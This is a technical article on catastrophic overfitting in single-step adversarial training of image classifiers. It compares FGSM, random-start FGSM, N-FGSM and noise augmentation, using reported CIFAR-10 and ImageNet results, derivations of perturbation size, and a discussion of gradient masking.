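# Preventing catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training: regularizers, noise schemes and their costs

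## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Adversarial training makes an image classifier more robust to deliberate tampering with its inputs. At every training step, an attack alters the images to make the network misclassify them, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. The attack takes most of the computing time because the standard version needs many gradient calculations per image. Fast adversarial training uses only one. Networks trained this way can come close to the robustness of the slower method, but a run may also fail without warning. Within about one epoch (a pass through the whole training set), the network loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks, while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

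### The attacker and the objective

An adversarial example is an image that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but that the network misclassifies. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on unaltered images of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack had altered them.

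Work on fast adversarial training mostly measures how far an altered image is from the original with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. An attacker with a perturbation budget ε may add any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε to an image x, as long as the result is still a valid image. The attacker can therefore change every pixel at once, but none by more than ε. In a colour image, this limit applies to each of the three colour values separately. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range.

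A threat model specifies what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. Here the attacker may make any change within the budget and knows the network's weights, so the attack is "white-box". A "black-box" attacker doesn't know the weights. The ℓ∞ budget is not meant to describe real attackers. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) use robustness within such a budget as a standard test bed and write that it is not an end goal for secure machine learning.

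Mądry and colleagues wrote the training goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, D for the data distribution and ℓ for the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. The trainer then looks for weights that keep even this worst-case loss small, which is the outer minimization. If some weights brought the worst-case loss close to zero, no attack within the budget would succeed.

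The inner maximization problem has to be solved separately for each image. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) notes that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. In practice, one runs an approximate attack and updates the weights as if it had found the true worst case. The justification is Danskin's theorem: for a smooth loss, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Neural networks are not quite smooth and no attack finds the exact maximum, so the theorem applies only loosely. Mądry and colleagues found that training still worked when the attack was strong. The trouble with fast adversarial training starts when the attack no longer approximates the maximum well.

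### One step or several

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of length α, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the perturbation back into the budget whenever it leaves:

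$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\delta^{(t)},y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

For one batch of images, training with each attack looks like this:

```
FGSM training
1  start:   δ = 0
2  attack:  g = gradient of loss(x + δ, y) with respect to δ
3           δ = ε · sign(g)
4           clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1
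5  update:  move the weights against the gradient of loss(x + δ, y)

PGD-K training
1  start:   δ = random point inside the budget (or 0)
2  attack:  repeat K times:
3              g = gradient of loss(x + δ, y) with respect to δ
4              δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
5           clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1
6  update:  move the weights against the gradient of loss(x + δ, y)
```

PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps. Testers often add restarts because the attack's result can depend on where it starts. PGD-50-10 runs 50 steps from each of ten random starts, and an image counts as robust only if all ten attempts fail. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered images.

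The compute each method needs can be estimated by counting its forward passes, which compute the loss, and its backward passes, which compute gradients from that loss. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pair per batch. FGSM training needs two, one for the attack and one for the weights, so Wong and colleagues count one epoch of it as two epochs of ordinary training. PGD-K training needs K + 1 pairs. By this count, PGD-10 training takes 5.5 times as much compute as FGSM training.

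FGSM training takes less time than PGD training in practice, though the measured ratio varies. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) used both attacks, under the same settings, to train ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and PGD training took 6,954, about 3.5 times as long. Wong and colleagues, who also used other speed-ups, reached 46.06% robust accuracy in about 12 minutes with a random-start variant of FGSM, and 50.69% in about 69 minutes with seven-step PGD.

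### When one step is enough

Suppose the loss around an image is a straight-line (linear) function of the perturbation everywhere inside the budget. Write g for its gradient. Then

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)=\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

and each pixel contributes its own term, independent of the others. The term for pixel i is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the greatest permitted size, so the best choice is δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). That is FGSM exactly. The loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, ε‖g‖₁, and no other perturbation inside the budget can raise it further. Additional steps would only lead to the same corner.

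The quality of the one-step attack depends on local linearity, meaning how closely the loss follows a linear approximation within the budget ε. A smaller budget helps because almost any loss is close to linear over a small enough region. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, FGSM with a small ε found nearly the same examples as PGD and was a reasonable attack to train on, but training on it with a large ε gave no robustness to PGD.

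A made-up example with two pixels shows what curvature does. Let the classifier have two classes, and let the loss be the usual cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The network errs when that probability drops below one half, which is when the loss passes 0.69. Measure δ in units of 1/255, so that the budget is 8, and suppose that for positive δ₁ and δ₂

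$$\ell = 0.20+0.4\,\delta_1+0.01\,\delta_2-0.05\,\delta_1^2$$

while moves in the negative direction only lower the loss. At the original image both slopes are positive, so FGSM goes straight to (8, 8).

| Perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) | Straight-line estimate of the loss | Actual loss | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), original image | 0.20 | 0.20 | correct |
| (4, 4), half the FGSM step | 1.84 | 1.04 | wrong |
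| (8, 8), full FGSM step | 3.48 | 0.28 | correct |
| (4, 8), PGD with four steps of 2 | 1.88 | 1.08 | wrong |

The loss along the first pixel's direction peaks at 4 and returns to its starting level by 8. The full step overshoots the peak and produces an image that the network classifies correctly, although half the step would have caused a misclassification. PGD avoids this by recomputing the slope after each step. After two steps the first pixel is at 4, where its slope is zero, and it stays there while the second pixel continues to 8, which gives the true maximum.

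Halving the full step cuts the error of the straight-line estimate from 3.2 to 0.8, because curvature errors grow with the square of the distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use the same second-order argument to explain why shorter perturbations make one-step training more stable.

### What the collapse looks like

In the best-known measured example, from the same paper, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and tracked its loss on the test images. Training showed no sign of collapse for more than twenty epochs. During that time, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so a single step was nearly as strong an attack as several.

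Within a single epoch, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss also stopped being locally linear in the same epoch. The cosine between the loss gradient at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy of it dropped from 0.95, almost the same direction, to 0.05, almost a right angle.

Measuring accuracy once per epoch is too infrequent to show how quickly the collapse happens. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found that validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next, then repeated the training and saved the network every 25 batches. The drop took 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints on either side of the drop, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. Someone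 who tracked only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would conclude that the run had improved.

A network that collapses usually does not recover its robustness. The plain FGSM run of Wong and colleagues finished with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD-50-10. But *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) describes a 200-epoch run that collapsed at epoch 22, recovered at about epoch 45, and collapsed permanently after epoch 72. That run used random starting noise, so such noise does not guarantee that training will avoid collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another run with random starts, at twice the usual budget (16/255), that ended at 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10.

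Collapse depends heavily on the size of the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found hardly any difference between plain FGSM, its variants and PGD-10 at budgets up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4/255 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, but at larger budgets than FGSM.

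Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, a slow decline in robustness that occurs even in PGD training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reported that the error rate under attack in PGD training rose from 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut to 51.4% at the end.

### How a bent loss surface defeats the attack

FGSM training does not minimise the min-max objective. It minimises a substitute in which the output of the attack takes the place of the inner maximum:

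$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\ell\big(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}(x,\theta),\,y;\,\theta\big)\Big]$$

The weights θ appear twice. They decide how the network classifies the altered image, and, through the gradient, they also decide how the attack alters it. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible network can therefore reach a low value in two very different ways. It can be robust, so that the loss is small everywhere inside the budget. Or the loss can curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there points somewhere useless, in which case

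$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}})\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)$$

and the attack produces harmless images. The substitute objective scores both outcomes equally well. Only the first is what the trainer wanted.

Their evidence came from large ImageNet networks trained with a variant of FGSM that takes a single step towards the class the network rates least likely. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 in an ordinary Inception v3 network and 0.02 in the adversarially trained copy. The trained copy's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not become flat around the images. Instead, the gradients pointed the attack in the wrong direction.

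They also checked whether the network had learned to withstand the attack or had merely weakened it, by testing the perturbations on an undefended network, Inception v4. Strong perturbations should mislead other networks too. Those computed on the ordinary v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, while those computed on the adversarially trained copy gave it 31.1%, so the attack itself had become weaker.

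The existence of such a solution does not explain why training reaches it. The update line of the algorithm above treats the perturbation as a fixed array of numbers, so the update does not directly reward the network for making the next attack fail. Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to FGSM training using only images perturbed by the full attack step, never the points in between. An update that lowers the loss at the full step can leave a stretch of misclassified images closer to the original, as in the two-pixel example, and training cannot correct these errors because it never uses those images. For each image, they tested 100 points along the FGSM direction, then counted the images classified correctly at the full step but misclassified at some fraction of it. The count rose in the epoch when PGD accuracy collapsed, fell to zero when the run recovered, and rose again at the second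 collapse. This timing fits their explanation well, but it is a correlation, and some earlier change in the weights could have caused both the misclassifications and the collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small enough to inspect by eye, at a budget of 10/255. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector known to amplify fine noise, and it kept growing while the others did not. With this filter, tiny changes to the image switch many units on or off, which sharply changes the gradient's direction. When they set that filter to zero, the cosine between gradients at neighbouring points rose from 0.08 back up to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not identify individual filters responsible for the collapse.

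Researchers agree less about what the network does with attacked images after the collapse. Pan argues that the weights drift, with little change in the training loss, until the training attack does nothing and the network is in effect training on clean data. Zhao and colleagues think that the perturbations carry a class-specific pattern and that part of the network has learned to read the label from it, much as a backdoored network responds to its trigger. As evidence, they point out that accuracy on attacked training images ends up at least as high as on clean ones. In their 16/255 run, however, test accuracy is lower under FGSM (76.62%) than on clean images (80.80%), which gives no sign that the pattern helps. The disagreement matters for designing remedies but hardly at all for recognising the failure, since PGD accuracy is near zero either way.

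### Gradient masking

This state is a form of gradient masking, in which the gradients are a poor guide for finding adversarial examples, so weak attacks fail even though such examples exist. One symptom is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, which should be at least as strong because they use the network's own gradients. The adversarially trained Inception v3 of Tramèr and colleagues had an error rate of 26.6% when they computed the one-step attack on the network itself, but 36.3% when they computed it on a different, undefended network.

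Masking also makes short iterative attacks unreliable as tests. In Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 accuracy was collapsing, so a trainer who used only three steps to save time would have missed the collapse.

For final measurements, most papers therefore rely on AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that does not need tuning for each new defence. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their step lengths automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are scaled up, because very confident outputs can drive the cross-entropy gradient to zero, which is another form of masking. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square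 Attack, uses only queries to the network, up to 5,000 per image, so masked gradients do not affect it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

### Where one can intervene

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by strategy, such as randomisation or adaptive step sizes, while Pan and Yao sort them by type of initialisation and regularisation and add a class of hybrids. For someone who has to change a training script, it is easier to group them by which of four parts of the algorithm they modify.

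- **The starting noise.** The attack can begin from a random perturbation instead of from zero, so that the gradient comes from a point near the image and not from the image itself.
- **The attack step.** The step can be shorter, or can vary from image to image or pixel to pixel. Kim and colleagues, for instance, test several points along it and train on the nearest one that the network misclassifies.
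- **The training loss.** An added penalty can discourage the bending directly, by charging for gradients that change direction, for curvature, or for outputs that differ between a clean image and its perturbed copy.
- **The weights or the stopping time.** The trainer can leave the attack and the loss alone, monitor accuracy under a multi-step attack, and stop before the collapse or put the weights back to an earlier or averaged state.

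## Adding noise before the attack step

Adding random noise to the input changes where the attack starts but leaves the loss, the optimiser and the number of gradient steps unchanged. Drawing the noise takes almost no time compared with a forward or backward pass, so these methods need about as much compute as plain FGSM training. FGSM-RS (random start) revived interest in fast adversarial training in 2020 but collapses at larger perturbation budgets. N-FGSM, from 2022, uses wider noise and drops one clipping step, and it stays stable at budgets where FGSM-RS fails. N-FGSM also undermines the most popular explanation of why FGSM-RS works.

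### FGSM with a random start

Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start in 2017, under the name R+FGSM. Their attack moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then takes an FGSM step of the other half, so each pixel ends either unchanged or changed by the full budget. Networks trained this way did not resist multi-step attacks. Wong and colleagues drew the start uniformly from the whole budget instead and took a longer step:

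```
FGSM-RS training
1  start:   δ = uniform random noise between −ε and ε, separate for each pixel
2  attack:  g = gradient of loss(x + δ, y) with respect to δ
3           δ = clip(δ + 1.25ε · sign(g), −ε, ε)
4           clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1
5  update:  move the weights against the gradient of loss(x + δ, y)
```

"Fast Is Better Than Free" adds uniform noise before the attack step, an idea drawn from "free" adversarial training, an earlier fast method that starts each batch from the perturbation left over from the last. Since an old perturbation has little reason to suit new images, the paper hypothesizes that any nonzero start would work. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a step of ε, robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 0.00% with a zero start, 42.37% with the left-over perturbation and 44.01% with uniform noise. Lengthening the step to 10/255 (1.25ε) raised the uniform-noise result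 to 46.06%, the best in the sweep. Steps above 11/255 ended at 0%.

FGSM-RS reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 15 epochs, which took 6.3 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The original PGD code took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of that difference comes from two techniques that Wong and colleagues borrowed from a competition in fast training: a learning rate that rises linearly to a peak and then falls back to zero, and half-precision arithmetic. Seven-step PGD with the same techniques reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so using a single step accounts for a factor of about 2.8.

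On ImageNet, FGSM-RS took 12.1 hours on four GPUs and reached 43.43% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 30.18% at 4/255. Free adversarial training took 52.2 hours and reached 43.28% and 31.08%, respectively.

Readers had good reason to doubt that training with a weak single-step attack could give real robustness, so Wong and colleagues also trained small networks on handwritten digits and computed their exact robustness with integer programming. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, no attack could succeed on 96.8% of the test images for the network trained with the single-step attack and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. This method does not scale to the networks and datasets in the rest of the literature, where robustness always means resistance to a particular set of attacks.

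### Where the random start stops working

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the training over a range of perturbation budgets, with five random seeds each. On CIFAR-10, the random start (FGSM-RS) raised the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%. Stopping each run before its collapse preserved some robustness, but at 16/255 FGSM-RS reached only 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

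The working range is narrower on other data and in larger networks. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that FGSM-RS collapsed at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and at 6/255 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 46.08% robust accuracy in a ResNet-18 but fell to 0.0% in a WideResNet-28-10, a deeper and much wider network. The recommended setting is therefore close to the point of collapse even on CIFAR-10, the benchmark that made it popular.

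Training for longer also brings the collapse back. Jia and colleagues (2022) found that the random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Wong and colleagues trained for at most 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, so they stopped before that point.

Results on ImageNet at 6/255 conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not collapse. De Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% for FGSM-RS. Chance or a difference in the training schedule could explain the disagreement, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion were unable to repeat the run with other seeds and de Jorge and colleagues report no error bars for ImageNet.

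### Does the noise add variety?

Wong and colleagues thought that the noise helps by making the attacks more varied. Plain FGSM and R+FGSM never train the network on pixel changes between zero and the full budget, and Kim and colleagues blame this gap for the collapse. Noise can produce these intermediate changes. In the earlier two-pixel example, if noise starts the first pixel at −4, a step of 10 takes it to 6, within the range of misclassified images that plain FGSM skips.

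Two observations by Wong and colleagues fit this account. PGD perturbations lay between zero and the limit more often on collapsed networks than on robust ones. And when they tested changes to R+FGSM separately on handwritten digits, with ten seeds per variant, the uniform start mattered most. The original version averaged 34.58% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points between seeds. A longer step alone gave 26.53%, the uniform start alone gave 72.92%, and both together gave 86.21% with a standard deviation under one point.

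Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by removing the variety from the perturbations of an attack that works. They ran ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, then pushed every pixel's change to exactly +ε or −ε before updating the weights, so the network trained only on corners of the allowed perturbation range, as in FGSM training. It reached 50.64% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the 50.48% from ordinary PGD training. Plain FGSM training in the same experiment ended at 0.00%.

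Training on intermediate changes is therefore unnecessary if the attack finds good corners. The experiment doesn't show whether variety could still help an attack that finds poor ones, since PGD uses ten gradients to find a corner and FGSM uses one. A direct test needs a one-step attack that works without randomness.

### Does the noise shorten the perturbation?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed such an attack based on a different explanation. The clip in line 3 of the listing often shortens the perturbation, and curvature affects a shorter perturbation less. Their Lemma 1 gives the perturbation's average size.

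Take one pixel whose gradient is positive. The noise is uniform between −ε and ε, and a step of length α shifts it upwards. A share α/(2ε) of the draws passes the limit, and the clip sets those to ε. The others stay where they landed, between α − ε and ε. Averaging the squared size over both groups gives

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2=\frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^2+\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int_{\alpha-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon}u^2\,du=-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

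where d is the number of pixel values and α is at most 2ε. A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry.

For α = 1.25ε, 62.5% of the pixel values end at the limit and contribute 0.625ε² to the mean squared change. The rest contribute 0.164ε², for a total of 0.789ε². The typical change per pixel is the square root of this, 0.89ε. With a budget of 8/255, that is 7.1/255, while plain FGSM changes every pixel by 8/255.

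The derivation assumes that the noise is independent of the sign of the gradient. This is exactly true if the loss is locally linear, because the gradient is then the same at every noisy starting point, but it is less accurate when the loss is curved. Even then, clipping limits each pixel's change to ε, so FGSM-RS perturbations can never be longer than those of plain FGSM.

The sizes line up well with the results of Wong and colleagues at 8/255:

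| Attack used in training | Typical change per pixel | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, step 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44.01% |
| FGSM-RS, step 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46.06% |
| FGSM-RS, step 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |
| Plain FGSM, step 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |

A step of 2ε moves each pixel to the perturbation limit, whatever the initial noise was. The perturbation is then as large as in plain FGSM, and training collapses in the same way.

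If length is what matters, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no noise should do as well as FGSM-RS at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with both methods and with plain FGSM, using five seeds and early stopping. Robust accuracy was 36.35% for plain FGSM, 45.35% for FGSM with the reduced step, and 45.60% for FGSM-RS. The reduced-step attack has no variety, since it changes every pixel by exactly 7/255, so this result is better evidence against the first explanation than the corner experiment. Because the runs were stopped early, the figures measure each network's best robustness and don't show which runs would have collapsed later. In a separate experiment without early stopping, however, networks trained with smaller FGSM steps kept their robustness, including against budgets larger than the one used in training.

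They also measured how the error of the straight-line approximation changes with perturbation length in real networks. They started with perturbations that changed every pixel value by the full 8/255, then set a growing share of those changes to zero, which shortens the perturbation but keeps its largest single change at 8/255. The error depended strongly on length in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and it was much higher along the FGSM direction than along random directions.

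The length of the perturbation does not quite explain some of their own results. FGSM-RS still works at a budget of 9/255, where the lemma gives a typical change of 8.0/255, but plain FGSM collapses at that size. The random start helped more than length alone would predict, so the noise seems to help in some other way too.

The shorter step is a limited remedy because the network trains on attacks within a smaller budget than the one it must withstand. The gap to PGD training therefore widens as the budget grows. Later methods address this by adapting the step to each image.

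### N-FGSM

De Jorge and colleagues started from a conflict inside FGSM-RS. The method counts the noise as part of the attack, so noise and attack step must share one budget, and more of one leaves less room for the other. They count the noise as part of the image instead. The attack then starts from the noisy image with its full step, and nothing pulls the result back towards the original:

```
N-FGSM training
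1  noise:   η = uniform random noise between −2ε and 2ε, separate for each pixel
2  attack:  g = gradient of loss(x + η, y) with respect to x + η
3           δ = η + ε · sign(g)
4  update:  move the weights against the gradient of loss(x + δ, y)
```

The published defaults are a step of ε and noise with a half-width of 2ε. At a budget of 8/255, the noise can move a pixel up to 16/255 from its original value, and the step can increase that distance to 24/255. Training therefore uses images outside the threat model, although evaluation keeps to the budget. The published algorithm also does not clip x + δ to valid pixel values.

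Clipping weakens the attack step when the noise is wide. If the method clipped each perturbation back to the budget, as FGSM-RS does, the step would have no effect on the quarter of pixels that start beyond the limit on the side to which the attack pushes them. Many others would lose part of the step. If noise and gradient are independent, the typical contribution of an 8/255 step would shrink to about 5.2/255. De Jorge and colleagues measured this contribution during training and found the same pattern. As the noise widened, clipped perturbations became more like pure noise and robust accuracy fell. The attack always kept its full step when perturbations were not clipped.

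To separate the effects of noise and step, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with nine combinations. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-50-10:

| Noise half-width | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 85.5 / 44.1 | 81.5 / 47.9 | 82.8 / 0.0 |
| 1ε | 85.0 / 44.4 | 81.6 / 48.2 | 77.3 / 49.7 |
| 2ε | 84.5 / 44.4 | 80.6 / 48.1 | 76.5 / 49.8 |

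More noise allows a longer attack step before training collapses. A step of 10/255 collapses with a noise half-width of 0.5ε but works with a half-width of ε, where a step of 12/255 still collapses. More noise does not make a stable run more robust, as robust accuracy hardly changes down each of the first two columns. The longer step also lowers clean accuracy, by about eight points between the first and last columns of the bottom row. Doubling the noise from ε to 2ε lowers it by one point or less.

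The shape of the noise seems not to matter. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly identical results (80.4% clean and 48.3% robust accuracy at the default setting), even though Gaussian noise has no upper limit. But the noise cannot replace the attack, since training on noisy images alone gave some robustness at small budgets and little at larger ones.

### Results across budgets, and the cost

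The next table gives robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds, with the same budget in training and testing:

| Budget | FGSM | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 56.3% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 58.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| 10/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.4% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.7% | 32.2% |

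N-FGSM did not collapse at any of these budgets, nor at 20/255 and 24/255, where accuracy is too low for most uses (40.16% clean and 15.3% robust at 24/255). Its clean accuracy stays within about a point of PGD-10's throughout. Its robust accuracy is lower than PGD-10's, and the gap grows from 2.2 points at 6/255 to 4.6 points at 16/255. The gap is larger on SVHN, where N-FGSM reaches 45.63% and PGD-10 reaches 53.95% at 8/255.

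Robust accuracy is lower under AutoAttack, as usual. N-FGSM keeps 44.36% at 8/255 but only 19.0% at 16/255, almost nine points below its PGD-50-10 result. PGD-50-10 therefore gives a reasonable estimate of robustness at the standard 8/255 budget but overestimates it at 16/255.

The method also avoided collapse on a long training schedule, which makes FGSM-RS collapse again. Its final robust accuracy was only 36.56% because of ordinary robust overfitting. Its best checkpoint reached 48.48%, barely above the 48.12% from the 30-epoch schedule.

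On ImageNet, N-FGSM was slightly better than FGSM-RS at every budget, with 17.12% against 16.49% at 6/255. De Jorge and colleagues changed their default settings for this experiment, halving the noise to a half-width of ε, using a step of 4/255 at the 6/255 budget, and adopting a modified learning-rate schedule they had found by accident while debugging. The schedule did not help the other two methods. Because N-FGSM was tuned so much more, its lead of less than a point is weak evidence that it is the better method.

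De Jorge and colleagues claim that N-FGSM needs a third of the compute of FGSM plus GradAlign, the best earlier method at large budgets. N-FGSM takes no more compute than plain FGSM, while GradAlign penalizes gradients that change direction, which requires double backpropagation (differentiating a quantity that is itself a gradient). The factor of three combines a count of passes with a slowdown that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had measured on one type of graphics card. N-FGSM is no less robust than GradAlign on CIFAR-10, where GradAlign has a robust accuracy of 48.14% at 8/255 and 26.64% at 16/255.

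### Longer perturbations that do not collapse

The size of an N-FGSM perturbation follows from the same kind of calculation as Lemma 1, and is simpler because nothing gets clipped. Write k for the half-width of the noise. Uniform noise has a mean square of k²/3 and the step adds α². The cross term between them averages to zero if the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, so

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2=\frac{k^2}{3}+\alpha^2=\frac{4\varepsilon^2}{3}+\varepsilon^2=\frac{7}{3}\,\varepsilon^2$$

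with the default values. The typical change per pixel is about 1.53ε, or 12.2/255 at a budget of 8/255. Simulated draws by de Jorge and colleagues came out very close to this value.

Plain FGSM typically changes the input by ε, and FGSM-RS by 0.89ε. N-FGSM typically makes larger changes than either, yet it is the only one of the three that stays stable at ε = 10/255 and above, so short perturbations don't explain its stability.

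The distance from the point where the attack takes its gradient cannot explain why one of the three methods collapses at 8/255 and another does not at 24/255, even though the straight-line approximation starts at that point. The methods hardly differ by this measure. N-FGSM always moves every pixel by exactly ε, as plain FGSM does, and the corresponding figure for FGSM-RS is about 0.95ε under the same independence assumption.

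De Jorge and colleagues also ruled out the opposite idea, that longer perturbations are protective. Training with a larger FGSM step and no noise still led to zero robust accuracy. FGSM-RS also collapsed when trained with a budget of 12/255 and tested at 8/255.

Shorter steps stabilise training, as the reduced-step experiment shows. But distance from the original image is a poor guide to stability because it counts random and adversarial changes equally, and most of the distance that N-FGSM adds is random. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found far smaller approximation errors along random directions, which suggests that the two kinds of change should not be treated as equal.

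De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise regularises the loss surface, keeping it nearly linear without an explicit penalty. They plotted the loss of trained networks over a plane spanned by the FGSM direction and a random direction. The surface was strongly distorted after FGSM and FGSM-RS training, both of which had collapsed, and close to an even slope after N-FGSM and GradAlign training. Input gradients also grew by several orders of magnitude in the collapsed networks, but stayed small in N-FGSM and PGD-10 training. These comparisons establish that N-FGSM networks are locally linear, but they don't explain how noise keeps them so, and de Jorge and colleagues leave that question to future work.

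### Noise as part of the image

A second group arrived at almost the same method from the other side. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, set out to make GradAlign cheaper. They first replaced its comparison of gradients with a comparison of outputs: the network should respond alike to an attacked clean image and an attacked noisy image. This took about half the time and worked slightly better. Next they dropped the comparison and simply mixed the two losses:

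$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(x+\delta_1,y)+\lambda\,\ell(x+\eta+\delta_2,y)$$

Here δ₁ is the FGSM perturbation of the clean image and δ₂ that of the noisy one. Raising λ made collapse less likely, and λ = 1, which ignores the clean image, worked as well as comparing outputs. They call the result NoiseAug. NoiseAug clips the attack around the noisy image. The attack starts at that image with zero perturbation, so clipping only reduces their step from 1.25ε to ε. This makes the update the same as in N-FGSM with its default step.

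Adding noise of this kind is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training images at random. Niu and colleagues tested whether other augmentations would also prevent the collapse. At 16/255, they combined plain FGSM training separately with Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image, Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which splices two images. All three runs ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 29.40% for NoiseAug. Evidently, NoiseAug does not prevent the collapse simply by supplying more training images. Niu and colleagues credit improved local linearity, but losing that linearity is part of the collapse, so their explanation comes close to restating the result.

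When they added the FGSM-RS random start on top of their own noise, robust accuracy fell from 48.16% to 46.36% at 8/255 and from 29.40% to 25.84% at 16/255, while clean accuracy rose by two and seven points. This agrees with what de Jorge and colleagues found about clipping. Noise leaves less of the perturbation budget for the attack only when it counts toward that budget.

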